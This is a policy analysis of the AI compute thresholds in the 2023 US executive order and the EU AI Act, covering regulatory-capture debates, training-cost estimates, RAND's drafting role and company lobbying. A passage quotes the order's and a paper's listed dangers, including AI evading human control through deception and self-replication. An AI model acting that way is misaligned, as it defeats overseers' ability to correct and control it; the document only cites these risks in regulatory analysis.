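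A license could fail to stop criminals and still stifle competition, since criminals would ignore it while law-abiding start-ups would have to get one or give up. But Kapoor and Narayanan's own example weakens the point about competition, at least for a high threshold. Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time, was trained on 384 A100 chips for 60 days, at a cost they estimated at under $1 million. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 6.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/160 of the executive order's threshold, so a license required only above that threshold would not have applied to Falcon's developers.

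Tom Wheeler was chairman from 2013 to 2017 of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, he wrote that broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices. According to Wheeler, the industry gradually got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licenses ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

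Spectrum licensing is only partly comparable to AI licensing. A spectrum license typically reserves part of the airwaves for its holder, whereas a government could license any number of safe models. Wheeler noted that open models, unlike airwaves, are plentiful. His experience is good evidence that license holders will lobby to loosen the conditions, but weaker evidence that licensing AI would create monopolies.

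### The July 2023 paper's warnings about capture

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed licensing in detail, was an obvious target for these critics. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and OpenAI published it on its own website. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai noted many of its authors' ties to OpenAI and Google. His main objection was that very few people would have the full version of a powerful model, and they would have far more power than those who could use it only through a restricted service.

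Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. They also saw a risk that rules based on private-sector expertise would be "biased towards pro-industry positions". To counter these effects, they suggested:

- subsidies to help smaller developers comply
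- powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position
- a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated
- detailed input from academics and civil society before a government starts to implement any of the proposals.

"Frontier AI Regulation" openly acknowledges the risk of regulatory capture, and Howard is among the people thanked for feedback. Some of its authors later argued in Lawfare that the turmoil on OpenAI's board in late 2023 had exposed the shortcomings of self-regulation, an argument that reflected poorly on OpenAI. Still, a company risks little by letting its staff co-sign a warning, and the paper's remedies for capture would work only if governments adopted them along with the license.

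### Would a high threshold exempt the products already on sale?

Other critics worried less about small firms than about everyone affected by existing models. In April 2023, before Altman testified, researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West published AI Now Institute's policy brief *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, which had more than 50 signatories. They argued that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm and that the companies building products on these models could not fix it all. They were writing about European law, but their argument applies just as well to an American compute threshold.

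| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Existing general-purpose models already cause harm | Laws against fraud and discrimination apply to AI too |
| The companies that build products on a model can't fix all of its faults | They control how people use it, which often matters more |
| So the original developer needs duties as well, starting at the design stage | Those duties could come from a separate law |
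| A threshold above GPT-4 gives its developer none | The threshold is for dangers that GPT-4 doesn't pose |

Critics concluded that a high threshold would mainly benefit companies with products on the market.

The reply that existing law already applies to AI is persuasive in some cases. Wheeler quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." A lender that uses a chatbot to discriminate has broken the law. It is less clear which law would require OpenAI to disclose its training data or to stop its model from inventing medical advice.

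Defenders of the threshold also say that other laws can deal with present harms. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that lawmakers should address the risks of current systems urgently and that frontier rules would complement those efforts. That works if lawmakers pass both kinds of law, but if they pass only a licensing law, existing products will be exempt, whatever the law's supporters intended. Kak told a House hearing in October 2023 that starting from scratch with new frameworks would cause delay and give current companies "significant influence on the scope and direction" of policy, according to Tech Policy Press. She wanted Congress to build on privacy, consumer protection and competition law instead.

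Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the attention to future systems on hype about AGI. She told Tech Brew (2023) that Nvidia and IBM didn't seem to play "that game so much", which might explain why they hadn't joined the July commitments. Both companies joined seven weeks later, though under wording that covered weaker models. Griffin (2023), who ran public policy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared the situation in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* to the early internet and social media, when governments had also let a few giant companies decide what came next.

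Wheeler thought licensing was "especially insufficient" if it covered only the most capable models. He preferred standards for a product's effects. The FCC, for example, certifies anything that emits a radio signal. The toy Tickle Me Elmo had to avoid causing interference, but its makers could choose how to design it. A similar AI standard would apply to Falcon as well as GPT-4.

This argument is incomplete as an accusation against the companies, because they didn't need a high threshold to protect existing products. Google and IBM proposed no compute threshold, and their plans would also have put no new duties on GPT-4. Anthropic suggested 10^26 but wanted tests for every model, including existing ones, once someone had worked out what to test for.

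### How raising the threshold affects the two complaints

A higher threshold exempts more small developers but also more products. The table shows this for models that existed in mid-2023. The costs are scaled from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations.

| Threshold | Cost of a run that reaches it | Covers Llama 2? | Covers GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | About $70,000 | Yes | Yes |
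| 10^24 | About $700,000 | No | Yes |
| 10^25 | About $7 million | No | Yes |
| 10^26 | About $70 million | No | No |

Ratner's complaint would have been serious if the threshold had been 10^23 operations, because an ordinary start-up could have needed a license. With a threshold of 10^26, the license requirement can shut out only companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. That could still include a well-funded challenger, or Meta if it wanted to release a frontier model openly, but not the academics and hobbyists whom critics often mentioned. The higher threshold also strengthens the complaint about existing products, because it doesn't cover GPT-4.

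A critic can argue both that the rules protect incumbents and that they do too little. Marcus feared rules that "entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity", and a license could do this if it was expensive to get and demanded little real safety. Wheeler made both complaints in a single paragraph. A critic who makes both has to propose changing what the license requires or adding rules for models below the compute threshold, because moving the threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

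The conflict was also only partial in 2023. Any threshold between about 8.4 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^25, including the European figure of 10^25, would have covered GPT-4 and left out Llama 2. A fixed threshold in that range would eventually have covered many more developers as chips got cheaper.

Supporters of compute thresholds disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield writes that it should rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it as algorithms improve, so that it still covers models that reach a given level of danger. Raising the threshold protects newcomers, but each generation of models eventually stops being covered, even if it is as dangerous as before. Lowering it keeps those models covered and gradually brings smaller firms under the rules.

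### The case that a narrow scope was right

Defenders of the proposal intended to leave out both small firms and existing products. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They thought that requiring a license for existing systems could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also saw an advantage in a compute threshold, because developers that spend more on compute tend to be more able to pay for compliance.

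Belfield adds that a government can concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, because frontier training depends on huge, visible data centers and a few chip suppliers. He argues that no academic group or start-up could raise the money for the largest future runs. When the executive order came out, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond was pleased that it used compute, because he thought a threshold was essential for singling out the laboratories that needed special oversight. "This *is* the light-touch approach," he wrote in a post collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. Some business leaders were also in favor, including Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the software company Dataiku. AIwire quoted him as saying that licensing put the country "on the right track", though he expected keeping pace with innovation to be the hard part.

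This case rests on the assumptions that severe dangers will appear first in the most expensive models and that such models will stay expensive. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. Anderljung and colleagues thought that if "millions of actors rather than a handful" could build frontier models, regulation might have to focus on how people use models and on defending against dangerous uses.

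Kapoor and Narayanan expected that day to come soon, which is partly why they opposed licensing. But the two sides may agree on the facts more than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan saw a few years' delay as a small benefit, not worth the surveillance it would require. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a few years to prepare vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA would be very valuable. So the disagreement depends heavily on how likely such a model is, and there was little evidence on that in 2023.

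### The case that officials had their own reasons

Belfield writes that governments' "profound national security concerns" drove the new rules, especially the fear that AI would help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons. He doesn't document how American officials settled on 10^26.

Some evidence suggests that people in Washington wanted strong oversight without prompting from OpenAI. Peter Welch told the May hearing that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, and compared it to the agencies Congress had created for railroads and Wall Street, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government on security, also called for "a licensing regime". According to Anderljung and colleagues, he wanted it to cover the compute used for models and to stop companies from freely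 sharing tools above a certain size and capability. They also cited a January 2022 poll, from before ChatGPT existed, in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

Senators at the same hearing were also wary of regulatory capture. Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and Richard Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger".

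In October 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. Yet in August 2026, the administration reportedly finalized an unpublished voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which Center for American Progress says are best described as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The process had begun after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that raised serious cybersecurity concerns. This suggests that officials who distrust a company can still choose a narrow scope, though it doesn't establish why Biden's officials chose theirs.

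This explanation doesn't account for where officials got their reasons. *Law Proofing the Future* cites three conditions that make AI prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, a few firms holding most of the resources, and an industry that knows much more than its regulators. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Amodei, for example, offered to brief senators privately on Anthropic's study of biological weapons. A senator who then voted for a frontier license would be acting sincerely, but on information from a company the license covered.

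*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers can shape rules to suit themselves without being dishonest. It adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies also have a stake in the rules because they have something to lose from AI, and that a powerful central regulator might end up serving them instead.

### What research on industry influence has found

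In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. These worries are much closer to the complaint about exempting existing products than to the fear of shutting out small firms. The study helps show how influence might work, but it relies on experts' judgments and doesn't trace any provision back to a company.

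For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments on 40 requests about AI from 10 federal agencies. They dropped short submissions, mass campaigns and attachments they couldn't read, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract each piece of evidence that a commenter cited, checked the results against 4,813 passages they had labeled by hand, and sorted the commenters by type.

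Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, they should have cited the most. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture policy by controlling information. However, a small cluster of organizations accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work.

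That is only partly reassuring, because the method counts citations and doesn't measure effects on policy. Anthropic suggested the figure 10^26 to the government, and if an official had copied it straight into a rule, a count of citations would not have shown it. Written comments also don't capture private meetings or the assignment that the White House gave Microsoft and three other companies in May 2023.

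Earlier research on business influence over federal rules in general is mixed. Tran and colleagues report that the first studies found little sign of disproportionate influence, but that later ones, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the time an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose suggestions they were rejecting, apparently to protect the rule in court.

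Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a match between a rule and a company's request doesn't establish capture on its own. The company may have persuaded the government with a good argument, or both may have relied on the same outside experts.

### Who supplied the number, and whom did it cover?

Two facts about the executive order would help to decide between these explanations. One is where officials got the figure of 10^26. Anthropic had suggested it in June, and Anderljung and colleagues used it as an example in July, but officials could also have simply picked the next power of ten above GPT-4. Records tracing the figure from a company to the order would show that the company had influence, but not that the public was worse off as a result. Evidence that officials worked out the figure on their own would make it hard to argue that the companies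 wrote the threshold, even if it suited them.

The dispute also depends on which developers the threshold covered, both when Biden signed the order and as training runs grew. If start-ups and open-source projects soon crossed it, Ratner and Ng had a point. AI Now's concern was more serious if several generations of popular products stayed below it. Defenders of the narrow scope would expect only a few large laboratories to be above the threshold, and their models to be more dangerous than those below it.

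## Where the executive order's number came from

Four public documents used a figure of 10^26 operations before President Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. Anthropic's comment to the NTIA came first, in June, and *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. In September the figure appeared in a report by the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, and in Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott of RAND, which helped the White House draft the order. No official seems to have explained publicly why the order used it, but the circumstantial evidence favors some explanations over others.

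### The paper of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of them affiliated with AI developers. Four were at OpenAI (Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who was also at the University of Toronto), two at Google DeepMind (Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho), one at Microsoft (Eric Horvitz) and one at Cohere's research lab (Sara Hooker). Yonadav Shavit gave Harvard as his affiliation but worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The other 15 came from universities, a law firm and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

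OpenAI contributed more than the head count suggests. According to the notes on the first page, three people, Markus Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, both set the paper's direction and did writing and research, and two of them worked for OpenAI. But authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer, according to the same notes, so the paper isn't evidence of OpenAI's official position. Anthropic had no author on the paper, though one of its founders, Jack Clark, is among those thanked for feedback.

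The number appears in an appendix about turning "frontier AI" into a legal definition, where Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" and went through several options. They used 10^26 in two slightly different ways:

- As a threshold, it would mark the point above which a law assumes that any foundation model might have dangerous capabilities.
- As "an initial blanket exemption", it would assure developers of smaller models that the law doesn't apply to them. A regulator could still decide that some larger models are harmless.

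They wanted the exemption to be clear so that the rules would not overburden small and academic developers, whose models they expected to add very little to overall risk. In both places the number is only an example, introduced the second time with the word "say". They gave the approximate cost of that much compute but did not explain why 10^26 was better than half or twice as much.

Besides lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, they suggested a way to handle openly released models that someone else trains past it. Models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold would have to meet minimal requirements before open release. With a threshold of 10^26, those requirements would start somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25. They would have applied to the open release of a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, but not to Llama 2, which was just below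 that range at about 8.4 × 10^23. The order's reporting conditions included no such lower threshold.

Some of the paper's authors preferred an alternative to the definition that the executive order later resembled. Their alternative covered any model trained with more compute than systems already in use. With GPT-4 in use, that threshold would have been about 2 × 10^25. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 would have been above it but below the order's threshold of 10^26.

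### What a run of 10^26 operations cost

Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of such a run at close to or more than $100 million in compute alone. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out a figure for the Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100. He assumed a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, of which the run achieves 40%:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

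At $2 an hour, that comes to $69 million. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and other mishaps, which gives $104 million. For the older A100, he assumed higher efficiency and a rental price of $0.80 an hour, and got $119 million before any allowance for mishaps.

The H100 estimate depends heavily on the number format. Clark assumed 8-bit numbers, which some leading laboratories were using. An H100 runs about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the same calculation would give $139 million, or $208 million with the allowance. These figures exclude salaries, data and the smaller experiments that come before a big run.

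Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run by March 2024, which fits the purpose of the exemption. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost roughly that much, so the threshold was a round number in both compute and dollars. People who started from a budget could have arrived at the same figure as people who started from GPT-4.

### What the order required

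The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used a capability definition and a compute threshold together. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Safeguards didn't take a model out of the definition. To settle who had to report, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, companies had to report:

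- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. On Clark's assumptions, a training run that reaches it costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The threshold also fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use model, which requires training on "broad data", because a model trained on little except protein sequences is narrow. The order covers such models only because its interim conditions apply to "any model".

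The cluster line is a speed, so dividing the general threshold by it gives the time that a cluster exactly on the line would need:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations a second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That is at full theoretical speed. At the 40% efficiency Clark assumed, training would take about 29 days. The owner of such a cluster could therefore train a reportable model within a month, which is a good reason to tell the government about the machine before anyone announces a training run on it. Using Clark's figure for chip speed, the cluster would need 50,000 H100s.

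A company developing or planning a covered model had to describe its training activities, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to submit the results of its safety tests. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests it had done for four listed dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

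The order required reports but no license, and it did not say what would happen if a model did badly in its tests. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Henshall that this was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond believed the government would step in and could order a company to delete the model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president influence industry for national security. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought using the act to demand disclosure was already "very aggressive" and using it to act against unsafe developers would be "a stretch".

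The order was much weaker than the licensing that OpenAI and Microsoft had supported. This may have been due more to the limits on what a president can do without Congress than to anything the companies wanted. According to Toner, an official said at a briefing before the release that Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all.

The order also adopted a narrow version of Microsoft's idea that data centers should check their customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, but only if those customers were foreign. The interim definition of such models covered training runs above 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the speed condition.

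### What officials said about the line

The closest thing to an official explanation is a secondhand account from Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended the briefing. He told Henshall that a Biden administration official had said the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading ones. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that people who had written such rules called the thresholds an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from more powerful ones to come.

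Henshall reported that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. On that trend, training compute would grow from GPT-4's level to 10^26 operations in about 14 months and to 10^27 in nearly three years. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 itself. Anyone who wanted a power of ten that excluded GPT-4 but covered its successor would therefore have chosen 10^26, even without reading anything from Anthropic.

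But the official explained only what the threshold was meant to do, and the companies had been asking for much the same thing. OpenAI's licensing proposals and most of the July commitments also excluded existing models. If the companies influenced the threshold, their more important influence may have been on the decision to exempt existing models, which almost settled the number.

Under the order, a company whose model crossed the 10^26 threshold would have had to report it but could have continued its work. Some criticism of the number overlooked this. ABC News quoted the investor Ben Horowitz, a partner of Marc Andreessen, asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. His objection would be stronger against a ban or a licensing requirement.

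### The other numbers people proposed in 2023

Many people had proposed thresholds by the time Biden signed the order, and the highest was a thousand times the lowest. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects many of these proposals. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, proposed the highest in Senate testimony in April. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed one of the lowest and wanted the United Nations to support a ban on models above it. Proposals in between came from an article Hadfield co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, the Future Society's report, and a letter to the Treasury, published by CNAS, about American investment in foreign technology.

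| Proposal | Threshold | Compared with GPT-4's compute | What it would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | 10^27 | 48 times | A report on the training run |
| Anthropic, June | 10^26 or higher | 4.8 times | Registration |
| Hadfield and others, July | Near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities | About the same or a little more | Registration |
| Future Society, September | 10^26 | 4.8 times | A possible ban |
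| Alstott, September | 10^26 | 4.8 times | Security rules and independent assessment |
| CNAS letter, September | Roughly that of current frontier models | About the same | Rules on investment abroad |
| Campaign for AI Safety, October | 10^24 | One-twentieth | A ban |
| Executive order, October | 10^26 | 4.8 times | A report |

Anthropic's comment is the only company document in the public record of 2023 that proposed a threshold of 10^26. The other companies had either suggested a compute threshold without giving a number or not suggested a threshold at all.

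The proposals that shared the number used it for very different purposes. At that threshold, Anthropic would have required a developer to fill in a form, while the Future Society would have considered stopping development altogether. This makes a coordinated request unlikely. It seems more likely that people with different aims all needed a threshold just above GPT-4 and picked the obvious one.

Hadfield's article also makes the paper look less like a company position. Six days after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Hadfield, one of its four authors with an OpenAI affiliation, publicly supported a registry that would start near GPT-4's level. A rival model that slightly surpassed GPT-4 could have been on that registry while using far less than 10^26 operations in training.

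### RAND and the drafting of the order

The number most plausibly reached the order through RAND. Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House before he joined RAND. On September 19, six weeks before the order, he recommended in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) that companies training the most powerful models follow strict security procedures. He suggested a threshold of ">10^26 operations, several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted the government to know about large computing clusters.

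In a 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reporting by *Politico* that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, which contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz is openly partisan in the letter and spends much of it accusing the Biden administration of censorship, but RAND didn't deny having helped.

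Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered many of the same subjects, but it was often weaker:

- Alstott wanted developers of frontier models to have good security. The order made them describe the security they had.
- Alstott wanted independent assessments and a way to hold back models that weren't safe enough. The order asked for the company's own test results.
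- Alstott wanted companies to screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences. The order encouraged screening and made it a condition of federal research funding.

The cluster thresholds also differ. Alstott's example was a machine with more than 10,000 advanced chips. By Clark's figure for the H100, 10,000 chips can perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the order's threshold. The same number of A100s would reach about a thirtieth of it. If White House staff worked from RAND's drafts, either the drafts had changed since September or someone raised the cluster threshold by a factor of at least five.

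Alstott told senators that existing models could already help terrorists plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, which went further than Amodei's testimony in July. But he didn't explain why his threshold left out every existing model. He may have thought it was too late to secure models already on the market, or that the next generation would be so much more dangerous that it deserved priority.

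RAND also had links to Anthropic. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic announced the trust on the day Alstott testified. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risk. Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

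Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Government documents obtained by the newspaper show that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded, to work on AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper also pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its account does not address the 10^26 figure.

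These connections show that people at RAND could easily have known Anthropic's figure, but not that Anthropic gave it to them. RAND's own numbers also changed. In April, before Anthropic's comment and the July paper, Matheny suggested 10^27. By September, Alstott was suggesting 10^26. RAND's staff may have adopted the figure that others were using, or they may have worked out that a threshold 48 times GPT-4's training compute would cover no models for years. Either way, the lower threshold was stricter for the leading laboratories, because their models would reach it sooner.

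### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Companies may have influenced the choice of number, but there is little documentation that they did. Anthropic suggested the figure in a comment to an agency of the Commerce Department, the department later assigned to collect the reports. But Anthropic offered the figure only tentatively, and no published email or draft connects its comment to the order. There is better evidence that companies influenced the decision to leave out existing models, since OpenAI and Microsoft openly asked for that and were in regular contact with the White House. But officials could have made the same decision because they thought GPT-4 wasn't dangerous enough to include.

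**Shared research** has more support. The order and *Frontier AI Regulation* have similar wording as well as the same number. The order's list of dangerous abilities includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", and the paper's includes "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Both lists also include helping non-experts to design and synthesize biological or chemical weapons. Two people working independently would be unlikely to describe the same danger in almost the same words. Anderljung and colleagues revised the paper on November 7, eight days after the order, so only the July text could prove who borrowed from whom. The borrowing probably went from the paper to the order, perhaps through RAND's drafts.

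The order still departed from the paper in places. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow biological models out of their definition and suggested more targeted rules for them, but the order set a specific threshold for such models. The letter CNAS published in September had raised the idea of separate thresholds for areas such as biosecurity, so this threshold too may have come from the small community of researchers who worked on the subject.

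Even if nobody lobbied for 10^26, an official who relied on the shared research would still have been relying partly on people from the companies. OpenAI employees did much of the work on the paper, and the head of RAND helped oversee Anthropic.

The White House may have chosen a round number just above GPT-4's training compute. This explanation fits what the official told the briefing and requires the fewest assumptions. There is no direct evidence for it, but it would explain why the order used the same number that Anthropic, the Future Society and Alstott used for different purposes. Most likely, people in a small field, working from shared research, settled on the nearest power of ten, and some of them helped write the order. This is an inference, and new evidence, even one email, could disprove it.

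The match between Anthropic's figure and the order's is little evidence that an official copied Anthropic's comment. The figures would very probably have matched even if the official had never seen the comment and simply wanted a threshold that excluded GPT-4 but covered its successor. A match on a more unusual figure, such as 7.3 × 10^25, would have been stronger evidence of copying.

A California bill introduced in February 2024 copied the order's wording, covering models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Anthropic had expressed the same quantity differently, as "10^26 FLOP or higher".

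The order's less obvious numbers would make a better test, because very few people would independently choose both 10^23 operations for biological models and 10^20 operations a second for clusters. If a company document from before October 2023 contained both, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

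## Which developers the American and European thresholds reached

Many of the companies that advised Washington also lobbied the European Union, which chose a threshold low enough to cover GPT-4. On December 8, 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed the executive order, EU negotiators agreed to put extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold and about half of GPT-4's training compute. Company lobbying therefore did not always lead to a threshold above the models already on sale.

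### What the companies asked for in Brussels

In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that would ban a few uses of AI, regulate "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and leave most others alone. It was not obvious where a model like GPT-3 fit, because people could use it for almost anything.

OpenAI worried that the law would treat such models as high-risk by default. According to Commission documents described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), three of its employees raised this with officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt tasks such as drafting job descriptions.

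OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put a shorter list of duties on foundation models. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these models a separate category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up OpenAI's white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

Perrigo fairly contrasts OpenAI's lobbying in Europe with Altman's public calls for regulation, but the company's positions were more consistent than the contrast suggests. In both the United States and Europe, OpenAI tried to keep the heaviest rules away from products it was already selling. Altman wanted licenses for future models, and training GPT-3 had taken only about 3 × 10^23 operations.

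In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. By October 13 Microsoft had accepted rules for foundation models, but only for "the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". It was therefore accepting some rules for GPT-4, which it already sold, three months after joining White House pledges that mostly exempted that model. It still wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market.

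Google rejected compute thresholds altogether in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper it circulated in October. It gave two main reasons:

- Compute tracks capability only while the model's design, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all of them. A small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs.
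- Two developers can use the same compute and take very different care over data and testing, so one model may be much safer than the other.

The first reason is good, but the second is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter, because a regulator has to choose which models to test before it knows which developers tested theirs properly. Google preferred to classify models by their performance on tests, which it compared to crash-testing cars. It conceded that suitable tests were not yet established, and it wanted voluntary codes to specify which evaluations would bring a model under the rules. Companies that helped write those codes would have had a say in whether the law covered their own models.

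The German start-up Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications, not models. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised the French start-up Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models. The two companies were Europe's best-known AI start-ups, and both had excellent access to government for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, and Mistral representatives dined with President Macron.

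Large companies had plenty of access too. Corporate Europe Observatory found in a November 2023 investigation that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI so far that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its preferred wording beside each institution's draft. These figures are good evidence of access, but not of which arguments changed anyone's mind.

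### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Parliament had wanted duties for every foundation model, so the talks that autumn were mostly about how many models to let off.

- **October 24:** Negotiators move toward stricter duties for the most powerful models only. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* notes that these would mainly affect companies from outside Europe.
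- **November 5:** Spain, which is chairing the member states' side of the talks, presents a draft along these lines.
- **Mid-November:** France and Germany are among the governments opposing the stricter tier, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports.
- **November 19:** The Commission circulates a compromise with codes of practice for models that pose "systemic risks".
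- **December 1:** France, Germany and Italy still want "mandatory self-regulation", according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models.
- **December 7:** A compromise text now automatically classes models above 10^25 operations as systemic, according to a Euractiv report summarized in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The text largely exempts open-source models from the lighter tier of duties.
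- **December 8:** The negotiators reach a political agreement.

It isn't clear who proposed the EU threshold. At a briefing reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission called it an "initial threshold" and suggested it was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. The Commission also said lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, since GPT-4 was the obvious example of a current frontier model. Perhaps officials didn't want to name companies.

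Defining the stricter tier by compute seems to have narrowed it. In the autumn, when negotiators were describing a top tier in terms of capability, the Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. In December, experts cited by Fortune (2023) thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. (Fortune mistakenly gave the threshold as operations per second.) The Commission could add other models based on factors such as their number of business users.

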